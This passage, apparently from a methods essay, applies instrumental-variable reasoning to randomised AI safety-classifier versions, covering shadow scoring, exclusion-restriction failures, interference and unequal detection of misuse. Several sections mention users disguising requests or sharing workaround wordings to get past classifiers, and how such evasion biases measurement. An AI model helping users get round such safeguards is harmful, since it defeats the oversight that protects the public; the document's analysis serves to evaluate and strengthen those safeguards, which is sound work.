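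Defaults are more promising, because many people never change them. After the GPT-5 router began choosing models for people, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited by The Decoder. If a company randomised the default by account, the default would be a strong instrument for the model people use, and anyone who disliked it could still pick another. OpenAI instead set the default by subscription, later removing automatic switching for users of the free and cheapest paid plans but keeping it for those on more expensive plans.

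### A worked example with a million users on each version

In an invented example, a company randomly divides two million accounts between two versions of a classifier. Both versions protect the same model throughout January. On 1 February the company moves all the accounts to a single version, so that it detects February's misuse the same way in both groups.

| | Strict version | Lenient version | Difference |
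|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Blocked at least once in January | 15,000 (1.5%) | 5,000 (0.5%) | 1 point |
| Misused the service in February | 3,700 (0.37%) | 4,000 (0.40%) | −0.03 points |

The calculation is the same as for the two bail judges:

effect of being blocked = −0.03 / 1 = −3 percentage points

If monotonicity and the exclusion restriction hold, each group contains 10,000 compliers, and they account for the entire drop of 300 in the number of people who misuse the service in February.

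The standard error follows from the ordinary formula for the difference between two proportions, divided by the first stage:

√(0.0037 × 0.9963 / 1,000,000 + 0.0040 × 0.9960 / 1,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 0.0088

The standard error is about 0.88 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −4.7 to −1.3. With 100,000 accounts in each group, the interval would run from about −8.4 to +2.4, so the company could not tell whether blocks prevented or caused misuse.

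With a first-stage F statistic of about 5,000, this design avoids the bias that affects studies of courts with few cases per judge. Its problem is noise from the 99% of users in each group who would get the same treatment from either version. In each group, 3,200 of these users misuse the service, and that number varies by chance. Even if the versions were identical, the number of people who misuse the service would typically differ by about 88 between the groups, and the effect to detect is only 300.

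Real versions may differ much less than these. Cunningham and colleagues list four generations of Anthropic's classifiers that refuse between 0.036% and 0.073% of requests in real traffic. The share of *users* with at least one refusal would be higher, since most people send many requests. But if two versions differed by only 0.037 percentage points in the share of users they block, the standard error in the example would be about 24 percentage points even with a million users per group, which is too large for the estimate to be of much use.

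### Letting both versions score every request

A company can run both classifiers on every request, act only on the verdict of the version randomly assigned to the user, and log the other verdict. It then has both verdicts for each request, whereas a defendant appears before one bail judge and nobody learns what another would have decided. Running a classifier on traffic and recording its verdict without acting on it is called *shadow scoring*. Anthropic has done this on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues shadow-scored traffic with their newest system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. They used the log to measure refusals and compute use, not what users did later.

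*Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on online experiments, treats the two verdicts like a pair of potential outcomes: whether a person would trigger the treatment in one group, and whether they would in the other. With shadow scoring researchers can see both, and the users in the example fall into three categories:

| Who would block the user | Users in each group | Misuse in February, strict group | Misuse in February, lenient group |
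|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 5,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Only the strict version | 10,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Neither version | 985,000 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 3,700 | 4,000 |

The 10,000 users in the middle row are the *disagreement set*, the people who send at least one request that one version would block and the other would allow. Everyone else meets the same verdicts in either group. The company can therefore set them aside and compare 5% with 8%:

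effect of being blocked = 5% − 8% = −3 percentage points

The estimate is the same as before, but the standard error falls to

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0035

or 0.35 points, and the interval narrows to between −3.7 and −2.3. Without shadow scoring, the company would need more than six million accounts per group for the same precision. (The two estimates match exactly because nobody in the example sends both a disputed request and one that both versions would block.)

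Directly comparing blocked with unblocked users in the strict group would have given +5 points (5.3% against 0.3%).

Technology companies already use similar methods for product tests. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, give the example of an online shop testing a new model for arranging product photos. The shop shows one model's arrangement, computes the other's in the background, and focuses the analysis on visits where the two differ. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (2019) describes an experiment whose analysis included only users who saw a particular advertisement or would have seen it if they had been in the other group.

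Computing everything twice takes a lot of processing, so Das and colleagues at Amazon tried checking only a random sample of visits. This still reduced the standard error by 36% in a real experiment. Sampling would work less well for a safety classifier. A popular product gets thousands of visits, so a few of them are enough to estimate roughly how often the orderings differ. But a user may send only one disputed request in a month, and a small sample would almost certainly miss it. Scoring every request now takes much less computation than it used to. The newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested adds 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation did, partly because only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second classifier, which is more computationally demanding.

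### Checking monotonicity request by request

With shadow scoring, the company can also use its log to count any requests that the lenient version blocks and the strict one allows. Court researchers can only check for such reversals indirectly.

Suppose the company finds 12,000 users in each group whom only the strict version would block and 2,000 whom only the lenient version would block. The first stage is still 1 point. Suppose a block lowers later misuse by 3 points among the 12,000 and by 9 points among the 2,000. Compared with the lenient version, the strict version then prevents 360 people from misusing the service but lets 180 others do so. The usual ratio gives −1.8 points, a weaker effect than in either set of users. With the log, the company can compare each set with its counterpart in the other group and estimate both effects.

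It is unclear whether real versions agree in this way. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, it checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use requests. Since the launch version had blocked almost all biology, the new one can't block many requests that the old one allowed, so monotonicity probably comes close to holding. The hacking classifier is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained version blocks a newly discovered way round the safeguards in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless coding requests. It is stricter overall, but it may allow some requests that its predecessor blocked.

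Two versions can block equally often but block different requests. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare refused 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, so an analysis based on those rates would have almost no first stage. But if the two systems refused mostly different requests, shadow scoring would find a large disagreement set, and the company could still estimate the effect of a block.

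Many classifiers score an answer as the model writes it, which can make the two groups of users incomparable. Suppose the strict version stops an answer after one sentence, while the lenient version would have stopped it after five. In the lenient group, the log shows that both versions would block the user. In the strict group, the model never writes the other four sentences, so the lenient version appears to allow the request. The user is then wrongly counted among those on whom the versions disagree, and the two groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. To prevent this, the service has to finish the answer out of the user's sight and have both versions score all of it.

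### Why only the first disputed request can select users

Both versions treat a user identically until that user sends a request on which the versions disagree, so the random assignment can't affect who reaches that point or when. The users who reach it in the strict group are therefore comparable with those who reach it in the lenient group, just as the full groups were on 1 January.

One person then gets an answer and the other is blocked, which may change what each of them asks next. Any group of users selected by their *later* requests is then partly a result of the treatment.

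Suppose that blocks have no effect on misuse in February. Each group's disagreement set contains 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are determined. Half of the determined users and 2% of the others will misuse the service that month, so the true rate is 6.8% in both groups. But the company starts its shadow scoring only on 15 January, after all 10,000 people in each group have sent their first disputed request, and it studies those who send another. In the lenient group, 40% of the determined users and the same share of the others send another. In the strict group, 40% of the determined users do, but only 10% of the others, because the earlier block put them off.

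| | Determined users | Others | Later misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict group | 400 | 900 | 16.8% |
| Lenient group | 400 | 3,600 | 6.8% |

The block now appears to raise misuse by 10 percentage points, even though it had no effect. Counting every disputed request separately would cause a similar error, because people who keep trying would be counted many times, and a block affects how often people try.

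This mistake is common. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) reports that at one time, about 10% of LinkedIn's experiments restricted to affected users were biased. One tested an improved way of suggesting contacts, which brought people back to the site more often. When LinkedIn began a new count partway through, it therefore included too many people from the improved version. In another, the software stopped showing a promotion to people who had seen it several times or clicked on it, and it also stopped logging them. Only people in the group that saw the promotion could disappear from the data this way, and the most active disappeared first. An AI company would make the same mistake if its software skipped the shadow classifier for accounts it had already blocked.

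LinkedIn dealt with a restarted count by drawing new groups and counting people from the very beginning. It also tests whether the numbers in the two groups match the intended split. The test adds up (n − E)² / E over both groups, where n is the number of people found in a group and E is the number expected. With an even split, chance alone pushes the total above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Disagreement sets of 10,150 and 9,850 users would give 4.5, enough to raise suspicion, and the 1,300 and 4,000 in the table would give about 1,375. This test, from Chen and colleagues, can't detect every problem. If the strict version drove away 300 harmless users and drew in 300 persistent ones, the group sizes would still match the intended split, but the two groups would contain different kinds of users.

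If users selected at their first disputed request stay on their assigned version until the end of January, some in the strict group will have five or six more requests blocked, and the estimate will describe the combined effect of all their blocks. A company that wants the effect of a single block could move every user to a common version right after that first request.

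## Where the exclusion restriction fails

In the worked example, the estimate that a block lowers later misuse by 3 percentage points depends on the exclusion restriction, which requires that the strict classifier affect misuse only by blocking people. A real classifier may also slow the service down, show users what triggered it, send their requests to another model and add strikes to their accounts. If any of this changes the behaviour of people who would get the same verdicts from either version, the estimate wrongly includes that change as an effect of the blocks.

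Hager and Krakowski ran into the same difficulty when they studied whether secret police surveillance in communist Poland led to more protest or less. The police had recruited some Catholic priests, who then recruited local informants. The Church assigned priests to parishes at random, so the number of informer priests in a municipality could serve as an instrument for surveillance. But an informer priest could also indoctrinate parishioners, as Huang and McCartan note in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025). That would change how much people protested even if the police watched them no more closely.

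### How a small direct effect becomes a large bias

Let β be the effect of a block on the compliers. Let γ be the *direct effect*, the average change in misuse that the strict version causes by any other route. Then

effect of assignment = β × first stage + γ

Dividing by the first stage gives

estimate = β + γ / first stage

so the bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage.

The first stage in the example is 1%, so dividing by it multiplies any direct effect by 100. Suppose the strict version lowers misuse by 0.02 percentage points because its answers arrive more slowly. The bias is then −0.02 / 0.01 = −2 points, and the true effect of a block is −1 point instead of the estimated −3. The strict group has 300 fewer misusers than the lenient group. Slowness accounts for 200 of them, spread over a million users, and blocks account for the other 100, but the estimate is calculated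 as if blocks on the 10,000 compliers accounted for all 300. If the direct effect were +0.02 points instead, the true effect of a block would be −5 points.

In the invented bail court, the first stage was 20 points, so dividing by it multiplied a direct effect by five. Safety classifiers block so few people that the same direct effect would bias the estimate much more. The bias can be large even with a larger first stage than a classifier's. In a simulation in *Improving instrumental variable estimators with post-stratification* (2023), treatment raised the outcome by 0.5 among the 15% of people who were compliers, and assignment alone raised it by 0.2 among everyone else. By the formula, the estimate should be about 1.6, more than three times the true effect.

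More data doesn't remove the bias. Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated studies with a direct effect of 0.05 and a treatment with no effect. With the first-stage F statistic held at 100, the bias grew from 0.05 with 100 people to 0.40 with 10,000, because a weaker instrument produces the same F in a larger sample. If the instrument's strength is held constant instead, the bias doesn't change, but the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. With ten million accounts per version, the interval in the slow-classifier example would run from about −3.5 to −2.5 and exclude the true value of −1. The F statistic, by then about 50,000, would not reveal the problem, since it measures only whether the versions block different numbers of people.

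### What else a stricter classifier changes

Some side effects don't bias the estimate. If every block comes with a warning, the estimate measures the combined effect of a block and a warning, which may be what the company wants to know. The bias comes from side effects on users who get the same verdict from either version, namely the 985,000 per group whom neither version blocks and the 5,000 whom both block. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses a series of examples to show that exclusion is likely to fail among such users.

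Imbens suggests in *Instrumental Variables* (2014) that researchers judge exclusion separately for each of these groups. He uses the example of a letter sent to doctors to encourage flu vaccination. Patients who would have been vaccinated anyway may get other kinds of care because of the letter, so exclusion could fail for them but be reasonable for patients who would go unvaccinated either way.

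**Delay** affects all million people in the strict group if the strict classifier must finish processing an answer before the user sees it. In the lenient group, 4,000 people misuse the service in February. If the delay made one in twenty such people leave, that would produce the whole direct effect of 0.02 points. A company can easily remove this difference by delaying the lenient group's answers equally. Shadow scoring also removes it if the service always waits for both classifiers.

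**False alarms** are blocks too, so the estimate already includes their effect. They become a separate channel when a company wants to know the effect of blocking a *harmful* request. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 compliers are honest and 1,000 are determined to misuse the service. Counting only the determined users as treated reduces the first stage to 0.1 points and changes the estimate to −30 points. If 0.3% of the honest users would have misused the service, annoying them enough to leave could remove at most 27 misusers, which would explain 2.7 of the 30 points. Annoyance could have a larger effect in the other direction. If 2% of the honest users learned to disguise their requests and later broke the rules, they would add 180 misusers, and the true effect on determined users would be −48 points.

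At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier blocked some questions that were very probably harmless, a precaution Anthropic calls a safety margin. The August 2026 update allowed many of these questions. If Anthropic had randomly assigned accounts to the old and new versions, nearly all the compliers would have been people with ordinary questions about health or biology, and the comparison would have measured how they react to a mistaken fallback.

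**Notices** can teach people what triggers a block. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention that exclusion would fail for patent examiners if they gave firms advice as well as ruling on applications, and an explanation of a block is a kind of advice. A notice that names biology as the trigger helps a nurse rephrase a question about a lab result, but it also helps someone who intends misuse. If both versions use the same notice, this help is part of the effect of a block. If only the strict version includes an explanation, the explanation also reaches the 5,000 users in the strict group whom either version would block. If it raises misuse among them from 6% to 8%, the strict group has 100 more misusers and the estimate moves from −3 to −2 points.

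**Fallbacks** to a weaker model change several things at once. The user sees a notice, and because the conversation stays on the weaker model, later harmless questions get weaker answers too. A person who then stops using the service may have disliked the refusal, the weaker answers or the implied accusation. The exclusion restriction fails outright if one version refuses a request and the other passes it to a weaker model, but both users are counted as "blocked".

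Fable 5's short-lived safeguard for AI development was hidden, so users would have lost capability without a notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card, which lists changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adjusting a small part of its weights as ways of making answers worse. If hidden weakening and a visible fallback reduced the quality of answers equally, randomly assigning the same kinds of flagged request to one or the other would come close to isolating the effect of the notice.

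**Sanctions** build up on an account. A user blocked by both versions may collect five flags from the strict version but only three from the lenient one. If the company suspends accounts after five flags, only the strict version keeps that user off the service in February, even though the user counts as blocked in both groups. If suspensions keep away 60 of the 300 expected misusers among these users, the estimate exaggerates the benefit of a block by 0.6 points.

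### When users share what they have learned

All these calculations assume that each person's behaviour depends only on that person's own version. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. For example, a blocked user who finds a wording that works can post it on a forum that people in both groups read. This can make the gap between the groups misleading even if its size doesn't change. A user on the lenient version can also pass an answer to a colleague on the strict one, which makes the versions look more alike than they are.

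Suppose that 3,800 users per million would misuse the service if everyone were on the lenient version, and that the strict version stops 300 of them. During the experiment, blocked users in the strict group publish wordings that add 200 misusers per million to each group. The company sees 4,000 in the lenient group and 3,700 in the strict group, and concludes that the strict version prevents 300 per million. But moving everyone to the strict version would double the number of people looking for workarounds. If that added 400 misusers per million, the total would be 3,900, which is higher than the 3,800 with everyone on the lenient version.

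The company can cause interference itself. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) lists the assumption that a person's version of a chatbot doesn't change because of other people's conversations. Its example of a violation is a chatbot that learns which arguments persuade people sceptical of elections and then uses those arguments on others. A safety team does something similar when it finds a new workaround in one group's traffic and retrains both classifiers to catch it. From then on, both groups' treatment depends on what one group did.

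Assigning whole organisations to a version, instead of single accounts, keeps sharing between colleagues inside one group. This would have mattered for the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, since Willison's extract puts the affected traffic mostly in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, where colleagues could have compared answers. The price is fewer independent draws. With organisations of m accounts each, the variance grows by a factor of

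1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar colleagues' behaviour is, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With 100 accounts per organisation and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 3. The interval in the worked example widens from between −4.7 and −1.3 to between about −6 and 0. A company could also put different shares of accounts on the strict version in different organisations, to see whether misuse among the *lenient* accounts rises with the number of strict ones around them. Neither method works for a public forum, which people in every organisation can read.

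### Why a model version is the worst instrument

A random split between two AI models is less suited to studying refusals than a split between two classifiers that protect the same model. One model usually refuses more than the other, but the models also differ from the first message in what they know, how fast they answer and what tone they take. Everyone in each group meets these other differences, while few people meet an additional refusal. With two classifiers, people's experience can be identical until someone sends a request the classifiers treat differently.

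Suppose the newer model refuses at least one request from an additional 1% of users. It also writes better phishing emails, which leads an additional 0.1% of users to misuse the service. This biases the estimated effect of refusals upward by 0.1% / 1% = 10 percentage points. If refusals actually lower misuse by 3 points, they would appear to raise it by 7.

Fresh and Shin, who study political conversations with AI, explain why random assignment to a chatbot doesn't randomise what happens in the conversation. In their example, a researcher assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks about their trust in democratic institutions. If the uncivil chatbot opens with the same provocation to a therapist and an internet troll, the therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it. The level of incivility therefore depends on the person as well as the chatbot, and the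 person's characteristics may also affect their trust in institutions.

Fresh and Shin consider it possible but demanding to use the assigned chatbot as an instrument for incivility. The assigned chatbot can also affect the opening message, the length of the conversation and its emotional intensity, any of which could change attitudes. Monotonicity is doubtful as well, because rudeness draws some people in and drives others away.

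Refusals raise the same difficulties. How often a model refuses depends on what the person keeps asking, which depends on the model's earlier replies. Shadow scoring can't solve this. A company could run the second model on the same opening message and see whether it refused. But the user might have asked something different after seeing that model's reply, and the log doesn't show how that conversation would have gone.

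### Comparing the users on whom both versions agree

Shadow scoring allows a direct test of the exclusion restriction for classifiers. If the restriction holds, people who would receive the same treatment from either version must have the same outcomes in both groups, apart from chance. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) uses this implication to test studies in which researchers can't tell who these people are. A company with a shadow log can identify each of them, so it can compare misuse between the two groups among users whom neither version would block, and again among users whom both would block.

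The table below compares two cases of the worked example. In the first, the strict version affects misuse only through blocks. In the second, a block lowers misuse by 1 point, and the strict version also lowers everyone's misuse by a further 0.02 points.

| Who would block the user | Users in each group | Misusers, lenient group | Misusers, strict group, if only blocks matter | Misusers, strict group, with the direct effect |
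|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 5,000 | 300 | 300 | 299 |
| Only the strict version | 10,000 | 800 | 500 | 698 |
| Neither version | 985,000 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,703 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 3,700 | 3,700 |

The totals are identical, so without the log both worlds give an estimate of −3. With the log, the difference is visible among users whom neither version blocks, where the strict group has 197 fewer misusers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

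The sharp test for court data would miss this violation. The strict group in the last column has more blocked misusers than the lenient group (997 against 300) and fewer unblocked ones (2,703 against 3,700), as that test requires. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) offers a related method for data that don't show which row of the table each person belongs to. It considers people whose treatment did not depend on their assignment, and calculates the smallest share of them that assignment must still have affected. In this example that minimum is zero.

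The log also reduces the bias by identifying users whom only the strict version would block. Among them, the first stage is 100%, so dividing by it doesn't magnify the bias. The comparison among these users gives 6.98% − 8% = −1.02 points, close to the true −1. In the simulation with 15% compliers, the bias also fell when the researchers could identify subgroups with a higher share of compliers.

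Subtracting the direct effect measured among the other users requires an assumption about how that effect varies between people. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) assumes that it is the same for everyone, in a study of pupils whose scores reach a cutoff at which teachers may upgrade their advice. In the classifier example, the same assumption would change the estimate from −1.02 to exactly −1, because the direct effect among the other users is 0.02 points. But the users with disputed requests misuse the service 27 times as often as those whom neither version blocks. If slowness drives away the same *proportion* of misusers in both groups, about 7%, the direct effect among users with disputed requests is about 0.5 points, and a block would account for only half of the −1.02.

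Several violations can slip past this test:

- Two side effects may cancel out, for example if slowness drives away 200 misusers and a more helpful tone attracts 200 others.
- The set of users whom both versions block is small. A gap of 40 misusers there would be within the range of chance, although it would shift the overall estimate by 0.4 points.
- Interference that raises misuse equally in both groups leaves no gap to detect.
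- Slowness may drive some people away before they send a disputed request. They then count as users whom neither version blocks, and the remaining users with disputed requests are no longer comparable. The check on group sizes described earlier can reveal this if enough people leave.

*Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects in Time Series* (2025) proposes the same comparison for data in which researchers can identify the non-compliers, and suggests running it on those most likely to violate exclusion, which improves the odds of finding a violation. For delay, those might be people who send hundreds of messages a day and never have one blocked. The company should choose this group using behaviour from before the experiment, because the delay may change how much people write.

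### How large the direct effect would have to be

A company without a shadow log can still ask how badly the exclusion restriction would have to fail to change its conclusion. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) frames this as how large a direct effect would make the estimate lose significance or change sign.

In the worked example the interval runs from −4.7 to −1.3, so a bias of −1.3 points would make the result statistically insignificant. A direct effect of 0.013 percentage points, or about 130 people in a million, would produce that bias. A direct effect of 0.03 points, or 300 people, would bring the estimate itself to zero. In the lenient group 4,000 people misuse the service, so the result would lose significance if the strict version drove away just over 3% of that number for reasons other than a block. Few companies could rule that out from general knowledge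 of their product.

The analysis of users with disputed requests is much more robust. Its interval runs from −3.7 to −2.3, so the direct effect among those users would have to reach 2.3 points to make the result statistically insignificant. An effect of that size equals 230 of the 800 users who would otherwise misuse the service.

A company can also report a range for the effect of a block. If it believes the direct effect lies between −0.01 and +0.01 points, the effect of a block lies between −4 and −2, or between about −5.7 and −0.3 with sampling error included. This range is only as reliable as the assumed limits on the direct effect. Comparing users whom neither version blocks could supply better limits. In the table's last column, that comparison would put the direct effect between about −0.035 and −0.005 points, which at least excludes zero.

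Ranges of this kind normally assume monotonicity, which two classifier versions may not satisfy. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) derives ranges that don't require it. These are wide when the researcher assumes nothing about exclusion, and they become narrower as the researcher assumes a smaller violation. If no effect size is consistent with the data under exact exclusion and the study's other assumptions, at least one of those assumptions must be false.

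No effect can exceed 100 percentage points, and that limit exposed problems in the bail example. It exposes almost none when misuse is rare. Here, assignment changes misuse by only 0.03 percentage points, and the estimate would break the limit only if that change were larger than the first stage of 1 percentage point.

An imperfect instrument may still be better than simply comparing blocked users with unblocked ones. In the strict group, blocked users were 5 points more likely to misuse the service later. For that figure to be the true effect of a block, the strict version would need a direct effect of −0.08 points, driving away 800 of 4,000 misusers by routes other than blocking. Huang and McCartan recommend this kind of comparison between methods. For each method, they calculate how badly its assumptions must fail to overturn a result, and they argue that choosing a method is an implicit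 bet on how badly the alternatives fail.

### More versions and more kinds of treatment

With three or more versions, a company can check whether different pairs of versions give the same estimate of a block's effect on misuse. Suppose a block truly lowers misuse by 1 point and the two stricter versions are slower than the lenient one. The stricter versions could either be equally slow, or the strictest could be twice as slow as the middle one.

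| Version | Users blocked | Misuse, equal slowness | Misuse, slowness rising with strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5% | 0.400% | 0.400% |
| Middle | 1.0% | 0.375% | 0.385% |
| Strict | 1.5% | 0.370% | 0.370% |

With equal slowness, comparing lenient with middle gives −5 points and comparing middle with strict gives −1. The mismatch suggests that something other than blocks affects the outcome. But when slowness rises with strictness, both comparisons give −3, so the test detects no problem even though the estimate is wrong by 2 points. Stricter classifiers plausibly tend to be slower, more annoying and quicker to add strikes.

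Even in the first case, a million accounts per version would be too few to detect the mismatch, because the 4-point difference between the two ratios has a standard error of about 3. A mismatch also doesn't prove that exclusion has failed, because this kind of test assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, as Chyn and colleagues explain. Different pairs of versions have different compliers, who may react differently to a block.

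A company could make better use of additional versions by separating the channels. It could run a fast and a slow copy of each classifier, four versions in all, and compare the two lenient copies to measure the effect of slowness. It could vary the wording of notices in the same way. Each split leaves fewer users in each group, and the company can test only the side effects it has thought of.

Another option is to count blocks instead of blocked users, which helps when the strict version blocks the same person more often. Suppose users blocked by both versions average five blocks on the strict version and three on the lenient one, while users blocked only by the strict version average two. The strict group then has 45,000 blocks and the lenient group 15,000. The strict group has 300 fewer misusers and 30,000 more blocks, so the average effect is −1 percentage point per block. Chyn and colleagues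 note that this average covers only people whose number of blocks depends on the version.

Using assignment as an instrument for the number of blocks also requires that the strict version never block anyone fewer times than the lenient one. Deterrence can violate this assumption. Someone blocked on their first request by the strict version might give up after that one block, while on the lenient version the same person might get an answer, grow bolder and be blocked three times later. A suspension after the fifth flag is also a separate treatment that the number of blocks doesn't capture.

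Studies of courts have had trouble with judges who choose among several punishments, because the standard method needs judges to disagree in a particular pattern. A company can create that pattern by using one classifier with one threshold and randomising only what happens to a flagged request. Version A answers it, version B refuses it, and version C passes it to a weaker model, so B and C each differ from A in only one way. If 8% of flagged users later misuse the service on version A, 5% on B and 6% on C, then refusing lowers misuse by 3 percentage points and switching to the weaker model lowers it by 2. The company could use version A only for requests it is willing to answer.

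### The effect of a version and the effect of one exchange

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to report the effect of assignment without dividing it by anything. In the worked example, the strict version lowers misuse by 0.03 percentage points, or 300 people per million. This estimate needs no exclusion restriction because it includes the effects of slowness, annoyance and suspensions as effects of the version. A company choosing between the two versions as they stand needs this number. Interference, as in the forum example, and retraining partway through can still distort it.

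The figure applies only to those two versions. If the company later fixes the slowness, the 300 may become 100, and nobody could predict that from the effect of assignment. The effect also tells another company little about whether blocking people deters them.

Fresh and Shin treat these as separate questions with separate answers. They use the word *policy* for the complete rule that determines each reply from the conversation so far, including the model, its instructions and its settings. A random draw between versions measures the effect of a policy:

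effect of the version = average of Yᵢ(strict) − Yᵢ(lenient)

The effect of a single reply compares two continuations of the same conversation:

effect of one block = average of Yᵢ(h, block) − Yᵢ(h, answer)

where h is everything the user and the model have written up to that point. Assigning versions at random doesn't identify this second effect, because users' own behaviour helps determine which conversations reach a block.

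They suggest delaying the random draw until a user sends a disputed request. Until then, all users would have the same service. A coin flip would then decide which classifier's verdict applied, and afterwards everyone would return to the same version. People who never send a disputed request would see no difference, so differences in speed and tone couldn't bias the result. The draw would also separate the effect of one block from the effect of blocks accumulating over a month, as long as the company didn't count the block towards a later sanction.

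Randomizing individual blocks measures a narrower effect, because it covers only the kinds of conversation in which the company is willing to randomize, which excludes the most dangerous requests. Each block still combines a refusal, its wording and a notice. Its meaning can also depend on what came before, since the same refusal may feel like an accusation after a long, friendly exchange but seem routine in reply to an opening message. Nearly every conversation is unique, so researchers must average over these differences or group conversations by a few features, such as topic or tone, and hope those are the ones that matter.

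One block might lower misuse among users with disputed requests from 8% to 7%, while a month on the strict version lowers it to 5%, and both estimates could be correct. Some of the strict version's effect may come from people it never blocks. If a whole organisation is on that version, an employee may hear from colleagues that it refuses certain requests and never send one. A coin flip at each disputed request can't measure this effect, because the employee sends no such request. The effect biases an estimate that divides by the first stage, and only a comparison of whole versions, assigned by organisation, includes it as a benefit.

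## How later misuse is observed, and what escapes observation

The worked examples so far state how many people misuse the service in February. A real company has to find those people, and it finds only some of them. If a safeguard changes the share of misuse that the company detects, even a randomized comparison can give the wrong answer.

### What a provider can count

Flagged requests are the most plentiful measure, but many come from harmless users. They also make blocking look worse than it is, because someone who tries five wordings after a block may produce five flags, while someone who gets an answer at once produces at most one. Counting flagged users instead of flags reduces this bias. Violations confirmed by a reviewer are more reliable but scarcer.

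Bans are easy to count, but they measure enforcement as well as misuse. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Its later updates reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update), 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 update), and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). The initial drop of about a third and the sixteenfold rise that followed may not reflect similar changes in misuse, because the company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, and a single operation can open thousands of accounts.

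Better detection can raise the number of reports even if users' behaviour stays the same. Anthropic sent 613 reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half it described only hash matching, which recognises known images, and for the second it also described classifiers. The classifiers probably account for some of the eightfold rise, but the figures don't show how much.

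The same flag can also leave different records depending on the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a request to Fable 5 was flagged, a weaker model answered it in Anthropic's own apps, but the API, the interface for developers, returned a refusal. In the coding tool Claude Code, the switch to the weaker model appeared only in a separate log entry. A researcher who counted only refusals would have missed the requests that the weaker model answered.

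Companies rarely see harm in the outside world. OpenAI banned a romance-scam network, probably in Cambodia, whose messages to ChatGPT suggested that it was handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. These messages were the main evidence, and OpenAI could not verify them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the company can no longer see influence operations once they go live and has to rely on outside research.

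### Equal misuse, unequal detection

Suppose the strict and lenient groups keep their own classifiers in February, the company counts each group's misuse with that group's classifier, and blocks have no effect on anyone.

| | Strict group | Lenient group |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users who misuse the service | 4,000 (0.40%) | 4,000 (0.40%) |
| Share of them the classifier catches | 80% | 60% |
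| Users the company counts | 3,200 (0.32%) | 2,400 (0.24%) |

The stricter safeguard appears to raise misuse by a third. The gap is more than ten times its standard error, so the company would be very confident in a false result. Dividing the gap by the first stage of 1 point would give an apparent effect of +8 points per block, because the division magnifies measurement errors as well as direct effects.

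Unequal detection can also hide a real benefit. If the strict version prevented a quarter of all misuse, its group would have 3,000 misusers. The classifier would catch 2,400 of them, the same number as in the other group.

### One measure for every group

The remedy is to measure outcomes the same way for everyone. In the earlier worked example, all accounts moved to a single version on 1 February for this reason. A company could instead have a separate classifier score both groups' requests without blocking any, and have reviewers check the flagged accounts without knowing which group each account belongs to.

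The common measure doesn't need to be perfect. If it catches a share s of misusers and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then

observed difference = (s − f) × true difference

If the measure detects 70% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users, a true difference of −0.03 percentage points appears as about −0.021. The measure therefore understates the effect, but it can't create a difference where none exists. It also adds about 1,000 false alarms to each group, which makes the estimate noisier.

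Bans don't meet this standard if violations from January count towards them. A user on the strict version may start February with four strikes and another on the lenient version with two, so the same offence could lead to a ban for only one of them.

The formula also assumes that the measure works equally well in both groups, which may stop being true once blocked users learn to disguise their requests. Suppose true misuse is 0.40% in both groups, and the common classifier catches 70% of misusers who write plainly and 40% of those who disguise their requests. If all of the lenient group's misusers write plainly but half of the strict group's do not, the company counts 0.28% in the lenient group and 0.22% in the strict one, and the safeguard appears to prevent about a fifth of misuse. The Facebook study had the same weakness, because it counted only the violations that Facebook's own systems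 caught.

Reviewers could look for the missing cases by reading a random sample of unflagged accounts, but they would find few. In this example, they would find about 18 misusers per 10,000 accounts in the strict group and 12 in the lenient one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing accounts that scored just below the cutoff would turn up more misusers per hour of reading, but would still miss the people who hide their misuse best.

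### One person with many accounts

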